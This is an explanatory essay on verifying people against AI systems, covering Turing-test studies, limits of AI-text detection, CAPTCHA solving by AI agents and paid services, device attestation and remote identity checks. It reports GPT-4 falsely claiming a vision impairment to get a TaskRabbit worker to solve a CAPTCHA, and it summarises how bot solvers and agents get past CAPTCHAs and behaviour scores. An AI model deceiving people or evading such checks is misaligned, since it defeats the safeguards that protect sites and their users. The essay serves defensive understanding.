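# Using AI to verify humans and using humans to verify AI

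## What it takes to verify a person or a machine

Verifying something means deciding, based on evidence, whether to accept a claim about it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made two kinds of verification depend on each other. Software checks whether people online are human, and people check whether the work and behaviour of software deserve trust. Suppose a bank lets customers open accounts from home. It receives a passport photo and a short video of a face, and its software has a few seconds to decide whether a living person sat in front of the camera or another program made the whole application. Now suppose an engineer at the same bank asks an AI system to change the payment code. The system returns four hundred lines that look fine, and the engineer has to decide whether they are safe to use for real payments.

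In both decisions, the claimant is the person or machine that the claim is about, and the verifier is the person or machine that decides whether to accept it. For the new account, the customer is the claimant and the bank's software is the verifier. For the code, the AI system is the claimant and the engineer is the verifier. A verifier can make two kinds of error. The false accept rate is the share of bad claimants, or bad outputs, that a check lets through. The false reject rate is the share of genuine claimants, or good outputs, that it turns away. Most checks have a threshold, and moving it to lower one rate raises the other. A bank could reduce its false accept rate to zero by refusing everybody, but it would then turn away every genuine customer.

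### Why error rates are not enough

The bank can't tell from either rate how many of its new accounts belong to impostors, because that also depends on who applies. For example, the bank might receive 10,000 applications and use a check that passes 98% of people and 2% of impostors. If 1% of the applicants are impostors, the check accepts 2 of the 100 impostors and 9,702 people, so about 0.02% of the accepted accounts are fake. If 90% are impostors, the same check accepts 180 of the 9,000 impostors and 980 people, so about 15.5% are fake.

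The share of impostors among applicants also changes who gets refused. When impostors are rare, 198 of the 296 rejected applicants are real people, so staff who handle complaints will mostly hear from real customers who were wrongly refused. When impostors are common, real people make up only 20 of 8,840 refusals. This second case is plausible because software can easily apply again after each refusal. An impostor with a 2% chance of passing each time needs 50 independent attempts on average, and each attempt raises the impostors' share of applications. The same arithmetic applies to the engineer. A reviewer who misses 2% of unsafe changes lets very few through if the AI system rarely writes them, but many if it often does.

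### Three grounds on which a check can rest

Some checks rely on a task that a genuine claimant can do and an impostor cannot. A familiar example is the CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. A test suite that sound code passes and broken code fails works the same way. These checks are easy to run because the verifier needs only the claimant's response, but they stop working once impostors learn to do the task. Kevin Gosschalk, whose company Arkose Labs sells verification systems, argues in Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* that developers can train a machine to do whatever a person can do. That claim is sweeping and comes from a vendor, but the evidence now supports it for short typed conversation.

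Another ground is something issued or held outside the channel, meaning the text, sound or pictures that pass between claimant and verifier. Examples include a passport, a secret key inside a phone, and a signed record of who wrote and reviewed a piece of code. A program that imitates a person's conversation perfectly still has no passport. But the verifier must trust the issuer, and must also trust that the rightful holder is presenting the evidence at this moment. Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell University, warned in the same article that a server receiving a fingerprint scan from a remote user has no guarantee that the scan is legitimate or that anyone oversaw it. In 2020, Juels and colleagues proposed CanDID, a system that gives people unique but private identities based on documents such as a driver's licence. Juels says it does not ensure that the person, rather than an AI,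 is behind the activity that follows.

The remaining ground is a certificate, which is evidence attached to an answer that makes it easy to check, whoever produced the answer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in seconds, whether it came from a mathematician, a program or a lucky guess. The essay *Automation and Validation* explains that an AI system that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided its user can tell which 10% is wrong. The user can't judge this by plausibility, because such a system is built to produce plausible answers. Weaker evidence than a certificate can still catch errors. For example, if the payments going into a transaction do not equal the payments coming out, something is wrong, though a balanced transaction may be wrong too.

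Certificates also have a weakness, because they cover only the claim as it was written down. *Automation and Validation* gives the example of collision-avoidance software for aircraft that had a formal proof of correctness, a mathematical demonstration that the program meets its specification. The proof assumed two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, so it left out most of the situations in which aircraft need the software. A certificate is also no use for the bank's identity check, because it is equally valid whoever produced it and so cannot show who did.

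### The imitation game and its reversal

The best-known check on the first ground is a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question "can machines think?" An interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. People often add a threshold, usually that interrogators should be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing gave that figure in a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as the criterion for passing.

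Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, played the game with large language models, programs that learn to produce language from vast amounts of text. They first posted results in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid participants from the online panel Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side for up to five minutes and then judged which witness was human. Some models received background information about the game and a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention.

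Across 1,023 games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73% of the time. A later replication on Prolific had 396 games of 15 minutes each, with nearly three times as many messages. It used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
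|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The three-party design matters because every round has one human and one machine, so the interrogator knows that half the witnesses are machines. In a two-party game, the interrogator meets one witness and says "human" or "machine", so the score of someone who suspects everybody depends on the share of machines in the pool. *Who are you?* describes a two-party game with over 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, in which 68% of all guesses were right but only 60% of those about bots.

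*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that by the logic of the test no machine should score above 50%, which would mean seeming more human than people do. It argues that higher scores show only that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the game, at which humans do poorly. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human and their own idea of an AI, and a model can fit those ideas better than most people do. Both explanations give reason to doubt conversation as an identity check. In Jones and Bergen's study, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried stock tricks for overriding a model's instructions, but few tried. They were not paid for accuracy and could not practise with feedback, so the study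 doesn't show how accurate trained judges would be.

In a newer test, run in Finnish, Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) expected Finnish judges to catch ChatGPT 5.2, because models see far less Finnish in training and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In 36 games in May 2026, the judges made 17 correct final choices and 16 wrong ones, with 3 undecided. Colloquial spelling and grammar misled them. In 23 exchanges judges cited colloquial language as the sign of a human, and they were right in only 2. The sample is small, however, and the researchers counted a result indistinguishable from guessing as a pass. Judges who would normally be right about two times in three could also have produced these numbers by bad luck. The Californian result for GPT-4.5 is much firmer, because interrogators there took the machine for the human significantly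 more often than chance.

A machine can also take the interrogator's role in the Turing test, as the bank's software does. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes that people often call the CAPTCHA a "reverse Turing test" for this reason. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's five-minute transcripts and asked them to identify the conversation between two people in each pair. On these pairs, the original human interrogators had been right 55% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses the statistics of word choice, scored 89%, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78%.

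Giving the witness the persona that fooled people also lowered the language model's accuracy from 96% to 59%, while GPTZero's held steady. GPTZero was 59% accurate on ELIZA, where Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models, not AI in general, and they warn that the best judges were newer than the witnesses and may have been trained on similar output. Human judges outperformed AI judges on speech, reversing the ranking. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested both on spoken dialogues and found that humans were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45% and the best reached 63%.

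### The limit on judging by output alone

A better judge can sometimes see what people miss, but there is a limit to how accurate any judge can be if it has only the output. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) pictures the sources as two lotteries, one that draws texts with the frequencies of human writing and one that draws them with the frequencies of a machine's. The judge receives a single ticket and has to name the lottery it came from. Total variation distance measures how far apart the lotteries are. It is the largest difference between the two lotteries' chances of drawing a ticket from the same group, across every possible group of tickets. For example, people might give the three possible answers on a form 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while a machine gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The largest difference is 10 percentage points, so the distance is 0.1. The distance is 0 if the lotteries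 are identical and 1 if no ticket can come from both.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this distance to bound every possible detector of AI text. The argument is short. A check that looks only at output amounts to a list of outputs that it accepts. The pass rate of genuine claimants is the chance that their lottery yields something on the list, and the same goes for impostors. Those two chances cannot differ by more than the widest gap over all lists, which is the distance itself:

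*pass rate of genuine claimants − pass rate of impostors ≤ total variation distance*

The false accept rate and the false reject rate must add up to at least 1 minus the distance. At a distance of 0.2, a check that turns away only 5% of people must let in at least 75% of impostors. The bank's check, which passed 98% of people and 2% of impostors, is possible only if the distance is at least 0.96. If both sources are equally common, even the best judge has an error rate of (1 − distance)/2, or 40% at a distance of 0.2.

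Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models write text closer to human text, and they offer some evidence. They found that the distance between GPT-2's output and ordinary web text shrank as the model grew, although they had to sort the vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation tractable. That is a crude measure on a model from 2019. The Turing-test transcripts suggest that human and machine text were still far apart in 2025. When GPTZero labelled single conversations instead of pairs, it was right about 77% of the time. On an even mix of human and machine witnesses, that means the share of humans it labelled human was about 55 percentage points higher than the share of machines it labelled human, so the distance was at least about 0.55. The human interrogators fell well short of the accuracy that this distance allows.

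Human writing also varies between groups, and the bound applies equally to the writing of any one group. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that if a model's output resembles a group's writing, a detector will either falsely accuse members of that group or miss the model's output. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) adds that a detector's designer can query AI systems to learn how they tend to write, but that this advantage does not remove the trade-off.

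Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, object that limiting a detector to one passage is artificial. Someone who suspects a social media account of being a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent draws from the same distribution, the statistical distance between batches of human and machine posts approaches 1, or complete separation, as the batches grow, unless the two distributions are identical. The number of posts needed grows with 1 divided by the square of the distance between single posts. A distance of 0.1 calls for roughly a hundred posts, and a distance of 0.01 for roughly ten thousand. In one experiment, giving a simple word-count classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its area under the ROC curve from 73% to 97%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

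Sadasivan and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute the premises. Sentences in one document depend on each other, a teacher cannot ask a student for several essays to settle one suspicion, and a person may write part of what a bot account posts. Chakraborty and colleagues have a version of their theorem for dependent samples, but it requires more samples as the dependence grows. Longer conversations have not helped much so far either. Jones and Bergen's interrogators still did poorly when given three times as long, and Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between the length of a dialogue and the accuracy of their judges. Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem is most useful to a platform that can watch an account for months, and of little use to a bank that sees an applicant once, for a minute.

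A person and a program can type the same sentence, and nothing in it settles which of them did. The engineer, however, needs to know whether an answer is right, which doesn't depend on who or what produced it. If two systems give the same answer to the same precise question, both are right or both are wrong. Correct and incorrect answers therefore never overlap, so the distance between them is 1 and the limit on output-only checks does not restrict checks of correctness. The engineer is limited instead by the time and skill that checking takes, which a certificate saves.

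Safety is harder to verify because it also concerns conduct. Code determines how a program handles each input, but not which inputs will arrive next year. An AI system that keeps acting after its review can match a safe system on every test and still behave differently later, so the verifier, like the bank, needs evidence beyond test results. Gosschalk would have websites ask the engineer's question and look for bad behaviour instead of checking whether a visitor is human. That would suit a shop, which loses nothing when a program buys and pays for shoes, but not an online vote, where a thousand ballots that show no sign of bad behaviour are worthless if one person's software cast them all.

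## Puzzles, behaviour scores and device checks

A bank that opens accounts online has to deal with software that fills in the same form thousands of times. The usual first defence is a CAPTCHA, short for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford, 2003) formally defines it as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass and current computer programs cannot. "Public" means that anyone may read the program's code, so the test has to stay hard even for an attacker who knows how it works.

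Von Ahn and colleagues borrowed the reasoning from cryptography, where a cipher counts as safe if breaking it would mean solving a mathematical problem that experts have been unable to solve, such as finding the factors of a very large number. A CAPTCHA relies on an unsolved AI problem instead. The designer has to show that any program with a high pass rate would also solve that problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution would be difficult to find. They concluded that a CAPTCHA is useful whether or not somebody breaks it, because it lets websites tell people from programs until it is broken, and breaking it gives AI research a solution to an open problem.

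This argument works only if the attacker has to solve the hard problem, and there is often an easier way. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a puzzle in which the visitor turns a round piece of a photo until it fits the picture around it. Two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences wrote a short program for it, using circle-detection mathematics from the 1970s. The program solved all ten test puzzles in 0.006 seconds each, and it did not advance AI research. An attacker can also pay a person to take the test.

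*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise of CAPTCHAs as economic rather than cryptographic: the task should be easy for a person and expensive for software. By that standard, a CAPTCHA can work even if programs sometimes pass it, as long as passing costs more than a fake account is worth.

### From distorted letters to silent scores

The first common CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters. As software learned to read them, websites moved to image grids, such as version 2 of Google's reCAPTCHA, which asks visitors to click every square that contains a bus or a traffic light. In 2023 Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and found that bots, according to published figures, were generally faster and more accurate. On distorted letters, people were right 50% to 84% of the time and bots more than 99%. Such a test turns away people more often than bots,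 and making it stricter worsens that problem.

A year later, Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer reported that their program solved 100% of the reCAPTCHA v2 challenges it met, in about as many rounds as people needed. They also found signs that Google's verdict depended heavily on cookies and browsing history. Salman and Bicakci (2026) point out in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* that the program had been trained on 14,000 images of 13 kinds of object and could not handle any other kind.

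Salman and Bicakci's own solver, from September 2026, removes that limitation by learning as it runs. It pairs a fast image recogniser with a slower general model that takes over when the recogniser's confidence is low. The recogniser then trains on the slower model's answers, so it usually learns a new kind of object after one or two encounters, without human help. The pair was right 85.4% of the time on images from 16 categories that neither part had seen before.

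A website can defend against the recogniser by altering its images in ways that people barely notice. In Salman and Bicakci's tests, this cut the recogniser's accuracy from 83% to 0%. The slower model still worked on the altered images, and retraining the recogniser on that model's answers brought its accuracy back to 65%. The researchers also simulated a year in which the website changed its alterations every month. The solver recovered each time, so a website can't assume that a bot it has blocked once will stay blocked. However, the simulation covers only this one countermeasure, and a real website could change the whole puzzle.

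Many websites no longer begin with a puzzle. Version 3 of reCAPTCHA runs in the background and scores each visit from 0 to 1, based on signals about the browser and the visitor's behaviour. The default pass mark is 0.5. Turnstile, from the internet company Cloudflare, also checks the browser in the background. Website owners like these checks because puzzles drive customers away. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) examined the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites and found one of four leading bot defences on 35,786 of them. Of those, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3.

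### How well AI models solve puzzles

In May 2025, puzzles still stopped most AI agents (AI models that operate a browser or other software by themselves). *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3% of them and the best agent solved 40%. In October 2026, *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised the scores of three commercial models on this benchmark by 21 to 26 percentage points over what the same models scored in a commercial browser agent. It changed only how the models worked through each picture, so a low score can reflect the software around a model as much as the model itself.

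*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten families of puzzle, with tasks such as sliding a piece into place, clicking icons in a given order and restoring scrambled tiles. In the basic version, only the final answer counted. Eight of the families also had a version in which a correct answer passed only if the recorded clicks, drags and moves formed a valid way of reaching it. The table shows the average success rates of the five strongest models.

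| Model | Ten families, answer only | Ten families, cluttered page | Eight families, answer only | Eight families, answer and process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

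Claude Opus 4.6's score fell the most, dropping from 96.5% to zero on the scrambled tiles once the process counted. But these results don't show how well such a check would protect a website. Song and colleagues' main results include no scores for people, so it's unclear from them how many genuine visitors the process rules would turn away. The researchers also tested general models, not models trained to satisfy the rules.

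In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology, to 97 people and ran three AI models through them 50 times each. On 13 tasks, the models scored about as well as people. A classifier given only the scores on those tasks did little better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 55%, compared with 88% for one given details of how each person or model worked, such as the order of their clicks or their reaction to a lost bet. On the CAPTCHA tasks, for example, people and models were equally accurate but moved across the grid differently. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company with a commercial interest in checks that distinguish people from machines.

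The researchers then trained models to copy people on three of the tasks. For ordinary commercial models, the average gap between model and human behaviour was 1.07 to 1.65 standard deviations. Training on people's individual choices reduced it to 0.40, and also targeting the behavioural measures themselves reduced it to 0.22. On tasks outside the training, the gaps were 0.62 and 0.66, and the targeted training no longer did better. A website could exploit this by changing its tasks often and keeping its measures secret. But the check would then depend on attackers not knowing how it works, so it would no longer meet the "public" part of the 2003 definition.

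Evidence on newer models is mostly anecdotal and conflicting. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of a Claude model so powerful that Anthropic restricts access to it. The model was asked to pick the odd shape out of a set, but it kept going over the same images until the challenge expired. Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a game made of CAPTCHA-like puzzles.

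### Why a capable model can fail a shape puzzle

To pass a puzzle, a model has to recognise the target, work out exactly where it is, click or drag accurately, keep track of what has changed and finish in time. Failing any one of these five steps means failing the puzzle, so a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes only 59% of the time.

When AI models fail image puzzles, they have often recognised the right object but cannot give its position correctly. One puzzle in the Bern tests shows many coloured rings and asks for the one with a gap. Pogorelec reports that the models mostly failed it even though their explanations were right. One model correctly described a cyan ring in the lower centre but could not give coordinates accurate enough to click it. Another model, Grok, found the insects in a grid of nine pictures but gave the wrong square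 numbers, once choosing square 10, which does not exist.

Agents can also fail by running out of time. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of reCAPTCHA v2 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56%, but GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the challenges timed out. Sometimes agents fail because they refuse the task. When Ousat and colleagues asked the AI browser Comet to log in to their test sites, it refused to fill in the forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication.

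These weaknesses do little to protect a website, because the attacker chooses the tool. GPT-4o and Grok each solved one of ten rotating-photo puzzles unaided, about what guessing among the eight possible positions would achieve. When they could call the Bern researchers' small program, both solved all ten. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes existing tests as "speed bumps" for such agents and proposes new kinds of puzzle. The CAPTCHA company hCaptcha is more optimistic and claims that its challenges "evolve in lockstep" with AI, according to United Nations University's *captchas losing ground to ai*. Keeping that up will be expensive if solvers can learn a new category from one or two examples.

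### What behaviour scores measure

Most published tests of silent checks come from companies that sell them. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five detectors, including Roundtable's own, and found that they differed significantly in how well they spotted AI agents. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test by another vendor, Resemble AI, in which six rival tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents and Resemble's own product caught at least 98.8%. Rijo points out that the company gave neither a sample size nor an error rate for people. The 98.8% means little unless we know how often the product also flagged people as agents.

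Ousat and colleagues of Florida International University ran live tests on their own websites. They tried four AI agents in browsers with different histories, making 20 attempts for each combination of agent and browser. In every fresh or newly set-up browser, reCAPTCHA v3 scored the agents 0.1. In a browser with a long-used Google account, successful attempts scored between 0.7 and 1.0, and the few failures came from agents that did not finish the login. The agents typed and clicked quite differently, but this did not affect the scores. Turnstile's results depended on how the agent controlled the browser, not on account history.

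On these sites, then, reCAPTCHA v3 mostly measured whether the browser belonged to an established Google account. This is reasonable evidence that the user is human, because most people have such an account and a long history takes time to build. But the account keeps its history when a program takes over the browser, and the same account worked repeatedly. A higher pass mark would not keep the agents out, because they already scored as well as genuine users, and it could turn away people who clear their cookies or have just bought a computer.

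### Paying people to take the test

Commercial services will solve CAPTCHAs for anyone who pays. Ousat and colleagues bought answers from seven of them, at advertised prices between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 in each of 100 attempts, and the six that offered Turnstile passed it just as reliably. Only two services accepted hCaptcha's puzzles. On the hard version, one passed every time and the other 58% of the time. Some services answered in under ten seconds, which suggests software. Others took between 40 seconds and two minutes, which Ousat and colleagues consider consistent with human workers or real browsers.

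An AI model can also hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to help with one. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers carried out the model's actions in the browser, so the test did not show that GPT-4 could have managed alone. But persuading the worker took only a short typed exchange, and newer models are much better at passing for human in such exchanges.

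Paid solving defeats every test of ability, even one that no machine could pass, because the verifier receives an answer from a real person and can't tell that this person works for somebody else. Under the limit on judging by output alone, the distance between genuine and bought answers is zero, so impostors pass as often as the workers they hire. Checking how the puzzle was solved doesn't help if the worker also does the clicking. At $3 per 1,000 solves, a CAPTCHA adds 0.3 cents to the cost of a fake account. A harder puzzle raises that price because it takes the worker longer, but it also takes every genuine visitor longer.

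The services did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, passing 23% of the time on average, though the best service passed 63% of the time. Ousat and colleagues attribute this to an answer from elsewhere carrying little of the history behind the score. They recommend going further by tying the verdict to a device or account that an attacker cannot easily move.

### Checking the phone instead of the visitor

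Google announced a check of this kind on 22 April 2026 as part of Fraud Defense, a broader service that now includes reCAPTCHA (Zhen, 2026, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*). When a visit looks suspicious, the website shows a QR code and the visitor scans it with a phone. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* gives the example of a risky order at an online checkout. Google's help page still describes the challenge as experimental. The challenge requires an iPhone or iPad running iOS or iPadOS 15 or later, or an Android phone with a recent version of Google Play services, a layer of Google software.

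Zhen does not explain what the phone certifies. Kushnir (2026), in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, argues that an Android phone must be using device attestation through Play Integrity, a Google service that depends on Play services. Kushnir writes for a competitor, but the inference is plausible. Google Cloud's *Prepare for Google Play's data disclosure requirements* lists a device-integrity response from Play services among the data that reCAPTCHA collects inside Android apps.

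Device attestation starts in the factory, where the maker puts a secret key into a protected part of the phone that can use the key but does not reveal it. To check the phone, a verifier sends it a new random number, which the phone signs together with a description of its hardware and software. The verifier then uses the maker's public key to confirm that the signature comes from a genuine device. The random number ensures that the answer is not a copy of an earlier one. With a service like Play Integrity, Google assesses the evidence and passes on a verdict.

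A valid answer is therefore good evidence that a genuine phone with approved software just responded, but much weaker evidence about people. Kushnir points out that a bot operator can set up a phone with its camera facing a screen, so that nobody needs to be present. Even when a person scans the code, someone else or a program may be using the website. The scan also cannot show that the visitor is unique, because one person can own several phones.

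Attestation also creates a privacy problem if websites or Google can recognise the same phone again. Privacy Pass, an internet standard published in 2024, reduces this problem by separating the check from the visit. One party, the attester, checks the phone. Another, the issuer, then signs tokens for it without seeing them. In the version that uses RSA, a common type of digital signature, the phone picks a random token *m* and a random number *r*. It disguises the token by multiplying it by *r*ᵉ, where *e* is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer signs the product by raising it to its secret power *d*:

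*(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r*

These calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large public number. The powers *e* and *d* cancel, so the phone can divide by *r* to get *mᵈ*, a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen. When the phone later presents the token to a website, the website can check the signature but cannot use the token to find out which phone received it, even with the issuer's help.

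Apple has supported such tokens on its devices since 2022. In June 2026, TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* reported that Cloudflare was developing another protocol against bots with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A website learns even less about the visitor from a token than from a direct attestation. The token shows only that some device passed a check at some point, and the device's owner could give the token to someone else.

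### Excluded phones and cheap phones

Some people's phones cannot pass the check. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* names LineageOS and /e/OS, two versions of Android that normally come without Google's software. Kushnir adds GrapheneOS, a security-focused version that some journalists and activists use. It can run parts of Play services but, according to Kushnir, still fails the integrity check. These users are real people, so every refusal counts towards the false reject rate. Kushnir also sees device checks as a question of power. In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let browsers attest to their own hardware and software. Mozilla objected that this would let device and operating system makers control access to the web, and Google dropped the plan.

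Google offers visual and audio challenges to visitors who cannot complete the phone check. As long as those remain available, an unapproved phone need not shut anyone out. But a bot that can pass the visual challenge, or whose operator pays someone to pass it, doesn't need a phone either. Google could close this gap by removing the challenges, but that would shut out people without an approved phone.

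The other common objection is that phones are cheap. Kushnir estimates that a suitable Android phone costs about $30, a one-off expense that a professional operator can easily absorb. This doesn't refute Google's case, because Zhen claims only that Google designed the challenge to make automated fraud "economically unviable", not impossible. Whether it succeeds depends mainly on how often each phone can pass. If a $30 phone lasts a year and can pass once a minute, it costs about 6 cents per 1,000 passes, less than the cheapest solving service charges. If it can pass only ten times a day, the cost is about $8 per 1,000, more than the most expensive service charges, and at one pass a day it is about $82.

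Zhen's announcement mentions no limit on how often each phone can pass. To enforce one, somebody has to count each phone's passes, which adds to Kushnir's worry about tracking. Kushnir argues that Google learns from each successful check which device visited which website and when. With Privacy Pass, the attester can limit how many tokens each phone receives without learning where the phone uses them.

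Kushnir prefers proof of work, in which the visitor's device must complete a calculation before the page opens. A single calculation is a negligible burden for one visitor, but a bot operator has to run thousands. Proof of work needs no approved hardware and no record of devices, but it doesn't test whether the visitor is human. Kushnir claims that the cost grows exponentially with the number of attempts. That is true only if the website keeps making the calculation harder, because at a fixed difficulty every attempt takes the same amount of computation.

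Whether any of these checks costs enough to deter abuse depends on the value of what it protects. Even at $82 per 1,000, a pass costs about 8 cents. At that price, a spammer who earns a cent from each fake account would lose money, but someone who resells concert tickets at a profit of $50 each would keep nearly all of it.

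## Liveness checks on faces, voices and documents

A phone check does not show who is holding the phone, so the bank also asks for an identity document and a picture of the customer's face. Software then checks them as a clerk at a counter would, but the bank does not control the camera or the room.

### The steps of a remote check

First the customer photographs the document, and software examines the image for signs of forgery. Then the customer takes a selfie, usually in an app that waits until the face is centred and large enough. A liveness check decides whether the selfie shows a living person who was in front of the camera. Matching software then crops the portrait from the document photo, converts both faces into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. If a step fails, the bank can let the customer try again or pass the case to a human reviewer.

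Each step can turn away genuine customers, so the whole chain refuses more of them than any single step does. Suppose the document step wrongly refuses 5% of them, the liveness step 5% and the match 1%. If these errors are independent, the whole chain refuses about 11%. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) had 3,991 people across the United States try five commercial products on their own phones. Four of the products refused between 10.5% and 15.8% of genuine users, and the fifth refused 53.1%. The researchers counted a refusal at any step, so the figures don't show which step caused the refusals.

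### Living, matching and new

A remote check can try to establish whether someone is a living person, whether they are the person on the document, and whether they have already enrolled under another name. These questions need separate answers, though people often treat them as one when they speak of "verifying identity". An attacker needs to defeat only the steps that block a particular fraud.

A thief with a stolen passport might hold a photo of its owner up to the camera. The document is genuine and the faces match, so only the liveness check can stop the fraud. If the thief uses their own face instead, the liveness check finds a living person, and only the face match can stop the fraud. A forger who puts their own portrait on a fake document passes both checks, because the living face matches the one on the card. A person who opens a tenth account with a tenth good forgery passes every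 step unless the bank searches for the face among its existing customers.

That search is much harder than comparing two faces. If two different faces match by mistake once in 10,000 comparisons, a single comparison is fairly safe, but a search through a million customers produces about 100 false matches for every new applicant. The bank must also keep all those faces on file, and Ari Juels warns in Communications of the ACM that large biometric databases are vulnerable to compromise. Most remote checks therefore leave the third question unanswered, and projects that depend on uniqueness have turned to other evidence, such as iris scans.

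The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested the document, matching and liveness steps separately and published the results under code names. The document step had the worst results. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports on seven systems tested on genuine cards from Maryland and California and on fakes obtained through a DHS investigations laboratory. Five of the seven accepted more fakes than the department's standard allows. One refused only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another refused more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted over 10% of fakes.

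The results for matching were better. DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, and ten met all the minimum standards, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. But when the impostor belonged to the same demographic group as the victim, the median system made 11 times as many false matches, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A thief who can choose among stolen passports will choose one with a similar face, so an error rate measured on random pairs of faces understates the risk.

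### What a liveness check looks for

A passive check examines an existing picture or video and requires nothing further from the customer. It looks for signs that the camera recorded a fake, such as the grain of printed paper, the pattern of a screen or the edge of a mask. Some of the most useful signs lie outside the face. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested passive software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found that errors rose for every algorithm when they cropped photos of a printout or tablet to remove its frame and the hands holding it.

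An active check makes the customer, or the customer's body, respond to something unpredictable. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1 separates voluntary from involuntary responses, according to slides from the identification research centre CITeR (2025). A voluntary response might be blinking or smiling at a given moment, or speaking words the system has just picked at random. An involuntary one might be the way skin reflects changing colours from the phone's screen, or the way a pupil widens. The random element works like the random number in device attestation, so a response recorded earlier will not match a new challenge.

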